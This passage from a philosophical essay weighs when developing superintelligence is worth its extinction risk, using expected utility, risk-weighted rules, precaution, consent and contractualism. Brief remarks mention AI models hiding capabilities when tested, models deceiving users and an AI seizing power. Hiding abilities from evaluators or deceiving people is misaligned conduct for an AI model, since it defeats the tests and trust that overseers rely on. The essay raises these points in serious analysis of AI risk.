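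Being unsure about the ceiling does not solve the problem either. According to Beckstead and Thomas, anyone who weighs theories of value by expected utility and gives any credence to a reckless one must act recklessly. For example, if a person is 99% confident that utopia is worth at most twice the baseline, and gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which it is worth a trillion times the baseline, the second theory will determine almost every choice.

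### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. With a threshold of one in 100,000, Pascal could refuse the mugger in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, and a one-in-a-million chance of utopia would be treated as zero.

The simplest rule for ignoring improbable outcomes fails because every outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. A superintelligence might have a 90% chance of curing cancer, but only a minute chance of curing it on a particular Tuesday in a particular laboratory. If we ignored each of these detailed outcomes, we would ignore the cure altogether. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which sets aside the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties.

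That version still gives the threshold too much weight. It implies that creating 10<sup>80</sup> happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. The threshold is also arbitrary. A person who refuses to bet everything on a chance of one in 100,000 will hardly be reassured when the chance rises to 1.1 in 100,000.

If very small probabilities were ignored, an unlikely utopia could not justify developing AI. The rule would not affect a dispute about a 10% risk, which is far above any sensible threshold. It could also lead developers to overlook a serious combined risk. If every developer ignored risks below one in 100,000, a thousand releases that each carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would together create about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

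### Caution in the values and caution in the rule

Jones and Bostrom allow for caution by assuming that each additional unit of wealth or year of life is worth less than the one before. Someone with such values will avoid many gambles even if they only maximise expected utility. But a person might value every unit of wealth or year of life equally and still dislike risk.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes Sheila, a keen birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species, however many she has seen. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers an expected 50, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first. Diminishing value cannot explain that choice, because each new species pleases her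 equally.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that allows for this, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a choice between success and catastrophe, the value of building is

*C* + *r*(1 − *p*) × (*S* − *C*)

where *r* turns the probability of success into a weight. If *r* leaves the probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square it, so that a 90% chance of success counts as 81%. If extinction is worth zero, the upside ratio must then exceed 1/(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

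Buchak suggests that a reasonable person can give the worse half of the possible consequences at most roughly five times as much weight as the better half (reported in Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). At that limit, a 50% chance of success counts as one in six. The last column of the table extends the limit to other probabilities by raising the chance of success to a power of about 2.6.

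| Risk of extinction | Ratio needed, expected value | Ratio needed, chance of success squared | Ratio needed near Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 385 |

At a 10% risk, even a very cautious person needs success to be only about a third better than the baseline. For Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life, squaring the probability of success lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 83%, and Buchak's limit lowers it to 75%. If success is disappointing and adds only 20 years, the break-even risk falls from 33% to 18% with squaring and to 15% with Buchak's limit. This kind of caution could therefore decide a dispute over a modest benefit, but most of the case for an enormous one still holds.

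Squaring the probabilities does not prevent fanaticism either. A one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so utopia would have to be worth a trillion times the baseline, instead of a million times, to justify the gamble. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, an outcome that valuable exists unless value has a ceiling.

Many people make choices that fit Buchak's rule. Offered either a certain $1 million or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, people tend to take the certain million. But they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in both options, so expected utility cannot justify both preferences, however people value the money. Buchak's rule can justify both because it gives extra weight to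 avoiding the worst outcome. This is evidence of how people choose, though they might be making a mistake.

A cautious person may favour building AI. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction without AI and a 5% risk with it, building is the safer option, and the more someone dislikes risk, the more they should favour it. Squaring the survival probabilities lowers the required ratio from 0.95 to 0.90. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, likewise wants policymakers to give more weight to a policy's worse consequences while still considering the downsides of precaution.

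### When caution favours extinction

Extinction may not be the worst outcome. In an earlier example, the upside ratio had to be 2.02 to justify a 1% chance of a future a hundred times as bad as the baseline is good. Squaring the chance of success raises the required ratio to 3.05.

Pettigrew imagines a case in which humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a long and extremely happy future, and a one in ten million chance of an equally long future of misery. The chance of extinction within a century is 1%, and most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre futures. Because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, expected value strongly favours preventing extinction.

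He then raises probabilities to the power 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring them. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value seeing 35 new species for certain about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The weight of the happy future drops to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so a person who cares about everyone's welfare should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity to one that tries to prevent extinction.

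Pettigrew does not endorse this advice. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the underlying ethics, but stays neutral himself. The same rule would favour survival if the miserable future were ten times less likely than he assumes.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who do not mind risk. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without asking the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to more cautious people when our choices could harm others. Since many future people will probably be cautious, even a bold person may have to choose cautiously for them.

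Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think that a duty not to impose serious risks without consent explains the climbing case better. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. They add that our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes those people will have, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution could guide us.

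Mogensen raises a related problem. Respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging each person's prospects by their own standards. But someone who would exist only if humanity survived has no prospects to compare across survival and extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most relevant reply for AI is that even someone who fears lasting misery above everything else would probably do better to work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to hasten extinction. People would be unlikely to agree to die out, and the realistic ways to cause extinction include war, climate change and a rush to advanced AI, all of which could make life worse for survivors. For example, an AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. So a person who gives great weight to the worst outcomes has no reason to welcome a dangerous launch as a quick and painless end.

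### Repeated gambles

Humanity will probably face many decisions about dangerous technology, and a policy that seems acceptable once may be disastrous if people follow it repeatedly. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He imagines a casino game in which you guess a coin toss correctly 75% of the time and each correct guess doubles your stake. If you start with $1,000 and bet everything on each of five tosses, you will end with about $7,600 on average but have a 76% chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, a formula from finance, you would bet half your money each time, and it would grow by about 14% a toss in the long run.

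Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, but pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a few people may die in accidents while everyone else grows rich. If they try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, they have one chance in 1,024 of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. He does not conclude that people should never take such a risk. Even the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he finds the idea of never trying to build AI depressing.

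The Kelly rule is compatible with expected utility theory. It maximises the growth of money over many bets, which also maximises expected utility for someone with logarithmic utility, but someone who valued every dollar equally would maximise theirs by betting everything each time. The rule also fits a single launch poorly, because nobody can bet half of humanity's survival, and a superintelligence that worked might make further gambles unnecessary. Taken literally, logarithmic utility makes losing everything infinitely bad, so it would forbid the vaccination as well.

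The ten gambles work like the devil's tickets, but in larger steps. If each success multiplied the value of the future by 2.2, taking all ten would raise its expected value to about 2.6 times the baseline but give humanity a 99.9% chance of dying out. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to stop at some point. An upper limit on the value of the future gives them a reason to stop, because each success leaves less to gain from the next gamble and more to lose.

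Small risks can also add up, so Häggström warns against accepting a 2% risk for each new model. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of survival falls to 82% after ten releases, 49% after 35 and 13% after 100. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If all the models relied on the same safety method, and the only danger was a 2% chance that it would fail at the first release, the combined risk would stay at 2%, because surviving that release would show that the rest were safe. But each new model is meant to be more capable than the last, so a method that controlled one might fail on the next. If the risk of each release stays near 2%, the total probably lies between 2% and what it would be if the risks were independent. It could be higher if the risk grows with capability.

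A release with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe has to make the future only about 2% better to break even, but 35 such releases together have to make it about twice as good. If their developers all count the same benefit, such as a cure for ageing, each release could seem justified on its own even though the 35 together are not. And if nothing could make the future more than twice as good, no series of 35 such releases is worth the risk.

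## What if nobody knows the probabilities?

A break-even risk is useful only to someone who has an estimate of the actual risk to compare with it. People can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel by counting the slots and check them by spinning the wheel a few thousand times, but nobody can do either for superintelligence. Decision theorists reserve the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "uncertainty" for cases where people know the possible outcomes but have no precise or meaningful probabilities for them, and "ignorance" for cases where they cannot list the outcomes. The decision about AI is mostly a case of uncertainty, with some ignorance, since nobody can be sure of having thought of every possible outcome.

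For unlimited wealth, Jones's model gives a break-even extinction risk of 7.1% at γ = 2. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for a lesser disaster were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. If these were estimates of extinction risk, the model would favor building the AI at 2% but not at 10%, so the decision would depend on which estimate was used.

Expected value depends only on the average probability, so one could average the candidate probabilities, but the weights are as hard to know as the probabilities themselves. Someone who considers slow and rapid progress equally likely gets 6% and builds, while someone who considers rapid progress twice as likely as slow progress gets 7.3% and declines.

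A very large upside makes it less important to know the probabilities. If success is worth 35 times the baseline, building has the higher expected value whether the risk is 2%, 10% or 90%, so people can disagree widely about the danger and still agree on the choice. If they want building to have the higher expected value on every credible estimate of the risk, the upside ratio must be large enough for the highest estimate. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a similar attitude, ambiguity aversion, in which people who lack sharp probabilities decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. For someone with this attitude, the claim that a large upside is required becomes more plausible the less anyone knows about the danger.

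### What the estimates can support

The following estimates include some that Scher and colleagues collected and some from 2026:

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | An outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
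| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-related disaster kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Most of these estimates lie between 10% and 25%, but they are less consistent than they look because they cover different events. A civilisation-scale disaster could leave billions of survivors. The 2023 survey asked about a world that already has AI better than people at everything. A respondent who answered 20% and thought such AI had a 50% chance of ever existing would put the overall risk at 10%.

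Other surveys do not collect probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher could hold that view and still put the chance at one in a thousand.

One alternative to gut feeling is to break the question into parts. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs have goals that let us live, or people can reliably detect and disable any that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed.

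If each of the four safeguards has a 30% chance of failing, the risk is 0.8%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 70% each it is 24%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that only someone unreasonably confident in these safeguards could rule out a significant risk. That seems right, but the estimate is imprecise. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 50% over 30% for all four, and that choice raises the risk nearly eightfold.

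The estimates are good evidence that many informed people consider the danger far from negligible. But nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts that were too low. The estimates therefore cannot establish whether the risk is 5% or 15%, and the argument that a modest upside is enough to justify development depends on differences of that size.

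### Choosing by the worst outcome

Some decision rules don't require probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, you would choose the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. This seems far too cautious unless you need at least 6 to survive.

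The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they should make sure even the worst position was tolerable. The economist John Harsanyi objected that people with no idea of the odds should treat every position as equally likely and choose the society with the highest average welfare.

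For AI, the risk of catastrophe under Harsanyi's advice depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With two outcomes, success and catastrophe, the risk is 50%. If success is split into spectacular and disappointing, there are three outcomes and the risk drops to a third, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational only under three conditions:

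1. People have no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities.
2. The cautious choice guarantees an acceptable minimum, and people care relatively little about gaining more than that.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that people could not accept.

He later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role and that the other two conditions are crucial. So a better estimate of the danger from AI would not by itself make maximin the wrong rule.

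The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for guarding against serious threats before anyone has proved them. Critics often call such rules vacuous or extreme. Gardiner (2004) answers that the principle has a defensible core if applied only where Rawls's conditions hold. He later added that the threat must be realistic, which excludes purely imagined catastrophes. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single rule can capture what careful people do, and instead offers a range of practices drawn from navigation.

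Gardiner's main example is climate change. He cites a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. People plausibly care little about a two-year delay when the alternative might be a ruined climate.

Gardiner's principle applies only when the benefits above the guaranteed minimum matter little. Defenders of AI think those benefits matter enormously. The principle therefore cannot refute their appeal to large benefits, because anyone who uses it has already assumed that they are wrong.

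### Whether AI meets the conditions

Probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic enough that leading researchers take it seriously. The dispute is over the gains and the guaranteed minimum, and the answer depends on which benefit and which person we consider.

If the benefit is wealth, people who already live comfortably may meet the condition, while the poor may not. If the benefit is a cure for ageing, the young and healthy may meet the condition because they can wait for a safer system, but the old and sick do not. On the impersonal view, delay does almost no harm, so precaution fits well as long as people can build the system safely later, but fits badly if declining now means never having it.

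Some philosophers read the condition more strictly and hold that certain outcomes are so bad that precaution applies however great the benefits are. That would defeat the sufficiency claim. But if no benefit could outweigh even the smallest chance of extinction, nobody could justify crossing a street. The strict reading therefore needs a threshold below which people may ignore the danger, and applying that threshold requires at least a rough probability.

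Buchak, whose own rule gives worse outcomes extra weight, considers maximin unreasonable because it gives better outcomes no weight. Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, does take better outcomes into account. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the best option in the same circumstances. Someone following the rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

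Suppose people have 40 years left and must decide whether to launch an AI that will either kill them or let them live for 1,400 years. If they launch and it kills them, they lose 40 years. If they decline and it would have worked, they lose 1,360. Minimax regret favours launching, while maximin favours declining. If success would bring only 60 years, they would lose at most 20 by declining, and both rules would favour declining.

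In general, minimax regret favours building if and only if the upside ratio is above 2, meaning that success would be worth more than twice the baseline. Some writers on precaution prefer this rule because it counts forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst case, which minimax regret sometimes fails to do. A worse defect for AI is that the rule gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one, so in Pascal's mugging it would require Pascal to hand over his wallet however little he believed the mugger's promise.

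### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. If governments must regulate whenever something might threaten health or safety, they must also refrain from regulating, because regulation carries risks too. A pesticide ban, for example, might cause a famine. Defenders of the principle usually reply that sensible versions apply only to severe threats, and that action and inaction are seldom equally dangerous. This reply works for most technologies, because a decision such as banning one pesticide does not put humanity's survival at stake.

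Maximin is less convincing for AI, because extinction is possible with or without superintelligence. Taken literally, maximin then provides no basis for choosing, since building and declining to build have the same worst outcome.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that a precautionary principle must not forbid the precautions it recommends. If it does, people should demand stronger evidence of danger until its advice is consistent. A rule against any conceivable chance of extinction would forbid both building superintelligence and declining to build it. A rule against acts that many experts think have at least a 5% chance of causing extinction within a decade might forbid only building it. Applying this rule doesn't require exact odds, because a person can be confident that ten years without superintelligence would be safer than a launch tomorrow even if they can't put a precise figure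 on either risk. But someone who shares Aaronson's hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers could judge waiting to be the more dangerous choice, and precaution would then favour building.

Bostrom objects that declining to build the AI doesn't guarantee anyone an acceptable minimum. He writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die of something within decades. If he is right, people who refuse the gamble have no tolerable position to protect, and his comparison with risky surgery is apt.

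The sentence is true, but it covers two very different outcomes: people dying at different times, most of them after a full life and leaving children behind, or everyone dying at once, including the children. Most people find an ordinary lifespan acceptable, even if they would like a longer one, and few parents would consider it as bad as their whole family dying next week. Bostrom's objection is much stronger for people who are already dying. It shows that there is no minimum everyone would accept, which is a serious problem for a rule meant to guide all of humanity.

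### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, places that burden on those who want to carry out a dangerous activity. Häggström applies this to AI, arguing that developers should convincingly demonstrate, before deployment, that the risk is small. A public statement from late 2025, which Scher and colleagues quote, goes further and calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable.

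Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI's threat to human survival, even without scientific certainty. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They concede that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires.

The burden of proving a technology safe need not require certainty, though critics complain that nobody can meet it and that it would therefore stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as proof up to some threshold, and adds that the burden affects what people bother to find out. If a product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems.

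The standard of proof can reasonably depend on the benefit. Regulators accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. Similarly, a developer with good evidence of a cure for ageing could ask for a more lenient standard than one with a slightly better chatbot. But a large benefit is not evidence that a system meets the more lenient standard.

Even a lenient standard would be hard to meet by testing. Statisticians need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. Nobody can run such trials for extinction, so developers instead test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make weapons. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet,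 and that users kept discovering new abilities in earlier models for months after release. A model clever enough to be dangerous might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so developers would have to know that the model was honest before they could trust the results.

Both sides can also share the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity should give some evidence that it could do serious harm, and those who want to pursue it should show why it probably will not. Critics of AI have met their share by pointing to models that deceive their users and to warnings from the developers themselves. Cappelen and colleagues would then ask the optimists which of the four survival stories they rely on, and why they expect it to hold.

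### The Trinity test

American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in July 1945. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had earlier raised the possibility that a bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, dismissed the idea at once, but the project had it checked because the stakes were so high.

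Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the calculations in a report. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They still found that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the fire would go out. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". But in their last sentence they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

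Häggström presents that sentence as a doubt that the project overrode. But the report dates from 1946, the year after the test, and also considers hydrogen bombs far larger than the Trinity device, so the sentence is poor evidence of how worried the physicists were in July 1945. They had done calculations before the test. In a 1991 interview that the forum user undefined314 quotes, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

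The novelist Pearl Buck gave a different account in 1959, after interviewing Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who helped to lead the project. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt this. Buck was writing 14 years after the test, and the surviving report compares gains and losses of energy without giving any probability. Bethe's recollection is also inconsistent with a risk only just below the limit. Compton may have meant the number as an illustration, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

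If he did set such a limit, it was far stricter than expected value required. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three chances in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If he had expected the bomb to save a million lives and had counted only people then living, he could have accepted a risk of one in 2,300, about 145 times higher. His reasoning was reportedly closer to maximin, in that he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

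The upside that originally justified the project was protection against a Nazi bomb, and many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the test, and the work continued with the aim of ending the war with Japan. That was a smaller benefit than saving the world from Hitler, but if the physics was right, the risk of igniting the atmosphere was so close to zero that even a small benefit was enough to justify the test.

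Häggström notes that the wording of OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 resembles that of the Konopinski report. The GPT-4 report described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. But the evidence behind it is much weaker. Konopinski and his colleagues knew the laws that governed the reaction, so they could exaggerate every doubtful number and still get a safe answer. Nobody has comparable laws for how an AI's goals develop in training, so its developers cannot yet make that kind of argument. Without it, they need a much larger benefit to justify going ahead.

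## May anyone take this risk on behalf of everyone?

AI companies announce their plans in public, so they could ask the world's permission, unlike the physicists who set off the Trinity test, whose bomb was secret. Going ahead without permission might be wrong even if the companies' calculations are sound and a launch would improve the prospects of everyone alive. If a stranger bet your savings at excellent odds without asking you, you would have a complaint even if the bet paid off.

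### Why medical consent does not transfer

A doctor who proposes a risky operation has to explain the dangers, and the patient can refuse for any reason. Häggström considers whether AI developers need the same informed consent from everyone they endanger. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would stop almost any large engineering project, and with it the technological progress that has created so much wealth. But if developers need the agreement of only some people, the rest face the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson, who would not call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

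Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. A country might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which could spare some regions deadly heat but disrupt rainfall in others. Nobody could opt out of the new climate, so philosophers who discuss such plans face the same problem with consent. AI is the harder case because people might be unable to shut down a superintelligence, whereas the particles would fall out of the air within a few years if the spraying stopped.

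Häggström gives up the medical model but still demands collective consent. He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand the subject. He adds that even a successful superintelligence would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. A larger upside therefore does not make consent less necessary, since people have more to agree to if a company plans to end ageing and most paid work than if it plans to release a better search engine.

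In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that the paper on timing never mentions consent, and sees in this a "shockingly elitist mindset". That is harsh, since Bostrom asks what would benefit people and leaves open who may decide for them. But even if Bostrom is right about everyone's interests, it takes a further argument to show that a company may act on them.

### When one person may endanger another

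Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk of harm by other people's actions, meaning a right that good enough reasons can override. According to *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024), many philosophers accept a right of this kind. The right cannot be absolute. If one neighbour drives a car, she slightly raises the other's chance of dying in an accident, and if he burns coal, he slightly raises her chance of lung disease. If each could veto the other's activity, the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

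Hansson also rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh the total harms. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could fix the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. If the manager vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if he does not. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to place so much of the danger on one man.

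Hansson's own proposal lies between these extremes. He allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. Requiring each individual risk to benefit that person would rule out driving, because a stranger's journey does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. But pedestrians may gain from a system in which they can drive too. People also exchange different risks, as when someone lives near one factory and buys the products of another. Hansson adds that the system must be fair. Otherwise it could give one class dangerous jobs and another the profits, so long as the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

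Advanced AI fits this pattern badly in one respect. Drivers impose on each other the same danger they face, but only a handful of companies could build a superintelligence, and eight billion people would face the danger. Under Hansson's rule, a benefit to one person does not help justify a risk to another. Building a superintelligence could still meet his test if success brought everyone at risk a fair share of the benefits.

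### Justifying the gamble to each person

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, also requires a justification to each individual. An action is right only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. As Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), contractualists compare complaints one at a time and never add them up. They would save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache. They also set aside impersonal reasons, so the value of a galaxy full of happy people could not justify a launch.

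Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) describes a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. On ex post contractualism, which considers what actually happens to people, the first vaccine is better. The second will almost certainly leave some children dead, and their complaint is far stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg.

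Frick defends the ex ante form, which judges each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The second vaccine gives her an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that, on the evidence available, they chose what was best for the child. Scanlon once held the ex post view but has changed his position, and he credits Frick's work.

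Although the theory would not permit Ann's death to prevent a billion headaches, its ex ante form can permit an AI launch that risks eight billion lives. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk of extinction and success would give everyone Bostrom's 1,400 years. Each person's expected life is then 1,260 years, far longer than anybody can expect without the launch. If the only alternative is never to launch, the ex ante form permits the launch and even seems to require it.

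Rüger thinks contractualists should reject the ex ante form. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, both forms of contractualism require you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante form then requires you to let one person die to spare 25 people their scars, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference.

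This is a good objection to the ex ante form in general, but it is weaker against a shared gamble. In the villain's game, one hostage dies for the sake of the others, whereas if a superintelligence either kills or cures everybody, no one dies for the sake of anyone else.

The ex post form does not clearly forbid a launch either. If the AI is launched and kills everyone, they all have a grave complaint, but if it is never launched, so does a child who dies next year of a disease it would have cured. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a general dilemma for contractualists. If they allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms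 people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that contractualists should discount a complaint only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. Once developers have trained an AI, its weights may already settle whether it will turn against us. A 10% risk estimate would then describe only what the developers do not know, and the discount would disappear. This view gives little practical guidance, since nobody could tell whether the objective risk was close to zero or close to 100%. But it supports reasonable suspicion of developers who say they did not know, when they could have studied the system for longer.

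Frick's example involves children, who cannot decide for themselves, so somebody has to act in their interests. Adults can decide for themselves, so a doctor who vaccinated an adult against her will would wrong her even if the vaccine was a good bet. Häggström makes a similar point about the suggestion that people who would refuse Bostrom's gamble are confused about what they want. He opposes paternalism that offers people much longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone, though he does not oppose all paternalism.

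### Whether everyone's prospects improve

The ex ante argument is simplest if a launch is good for each person, which depends on how large the benefits of success would be. The table shows the break-even risk for people with different numbers of years left to live. The last column shows how a launch with a 30% risk would change their life expectancy if success added 20 years.

| Years left without AI | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Change in expected years at a 30% risk, if success adds 20 |
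|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% | +12.5 |
| 20 | 98.6% | 50% | +8 |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | +2 |
| 60 | 96% | 25% | −4 |
| 80 | 94% | 20% | −10 |

At a 30% risk, launching for the modest success would still raise the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left, but a young child would lose ten expected years, so the launch would no longer be in everyone's interest. Contractualists would then have to compare the strongest complaints on each side. A person with five years left would lose 12.5 expected years if nobody launched, more than the child would lose from a launch. On that comparison, the ex ante form favours launching up to a risk of about 32%.

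Launching AI with an enormous upside looks good for everyone only when compared with never launching it. Suppose people could launch it now at a 20% risk of catastrophe or in ten years at a 5% risk. A healthy 20-year-old would almost certainly survive the wait, so waiting would raise their chance of seeing a success from 80% to 94%. For someone with a life expectancy of five years, waiting would lower that chance to about 13%. No launch date is best for both of them, no matter how long people would live after a success.

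People also differ in how they feel about risk. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that the ex ante approach ignores this, so some people could reasonably reject the risks it permits. For someone with 40 years left to live, accepting a 20% chance of immediate death in exchange for 20 more years raises their expected remaining life to 48 years. A cautious person might still refuse, and it would be odd to tell them they had no complaint because the gamble raised their life expectancy.

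### Who counts as worst off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching AI sooner, because they have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain from a success, and the old and sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

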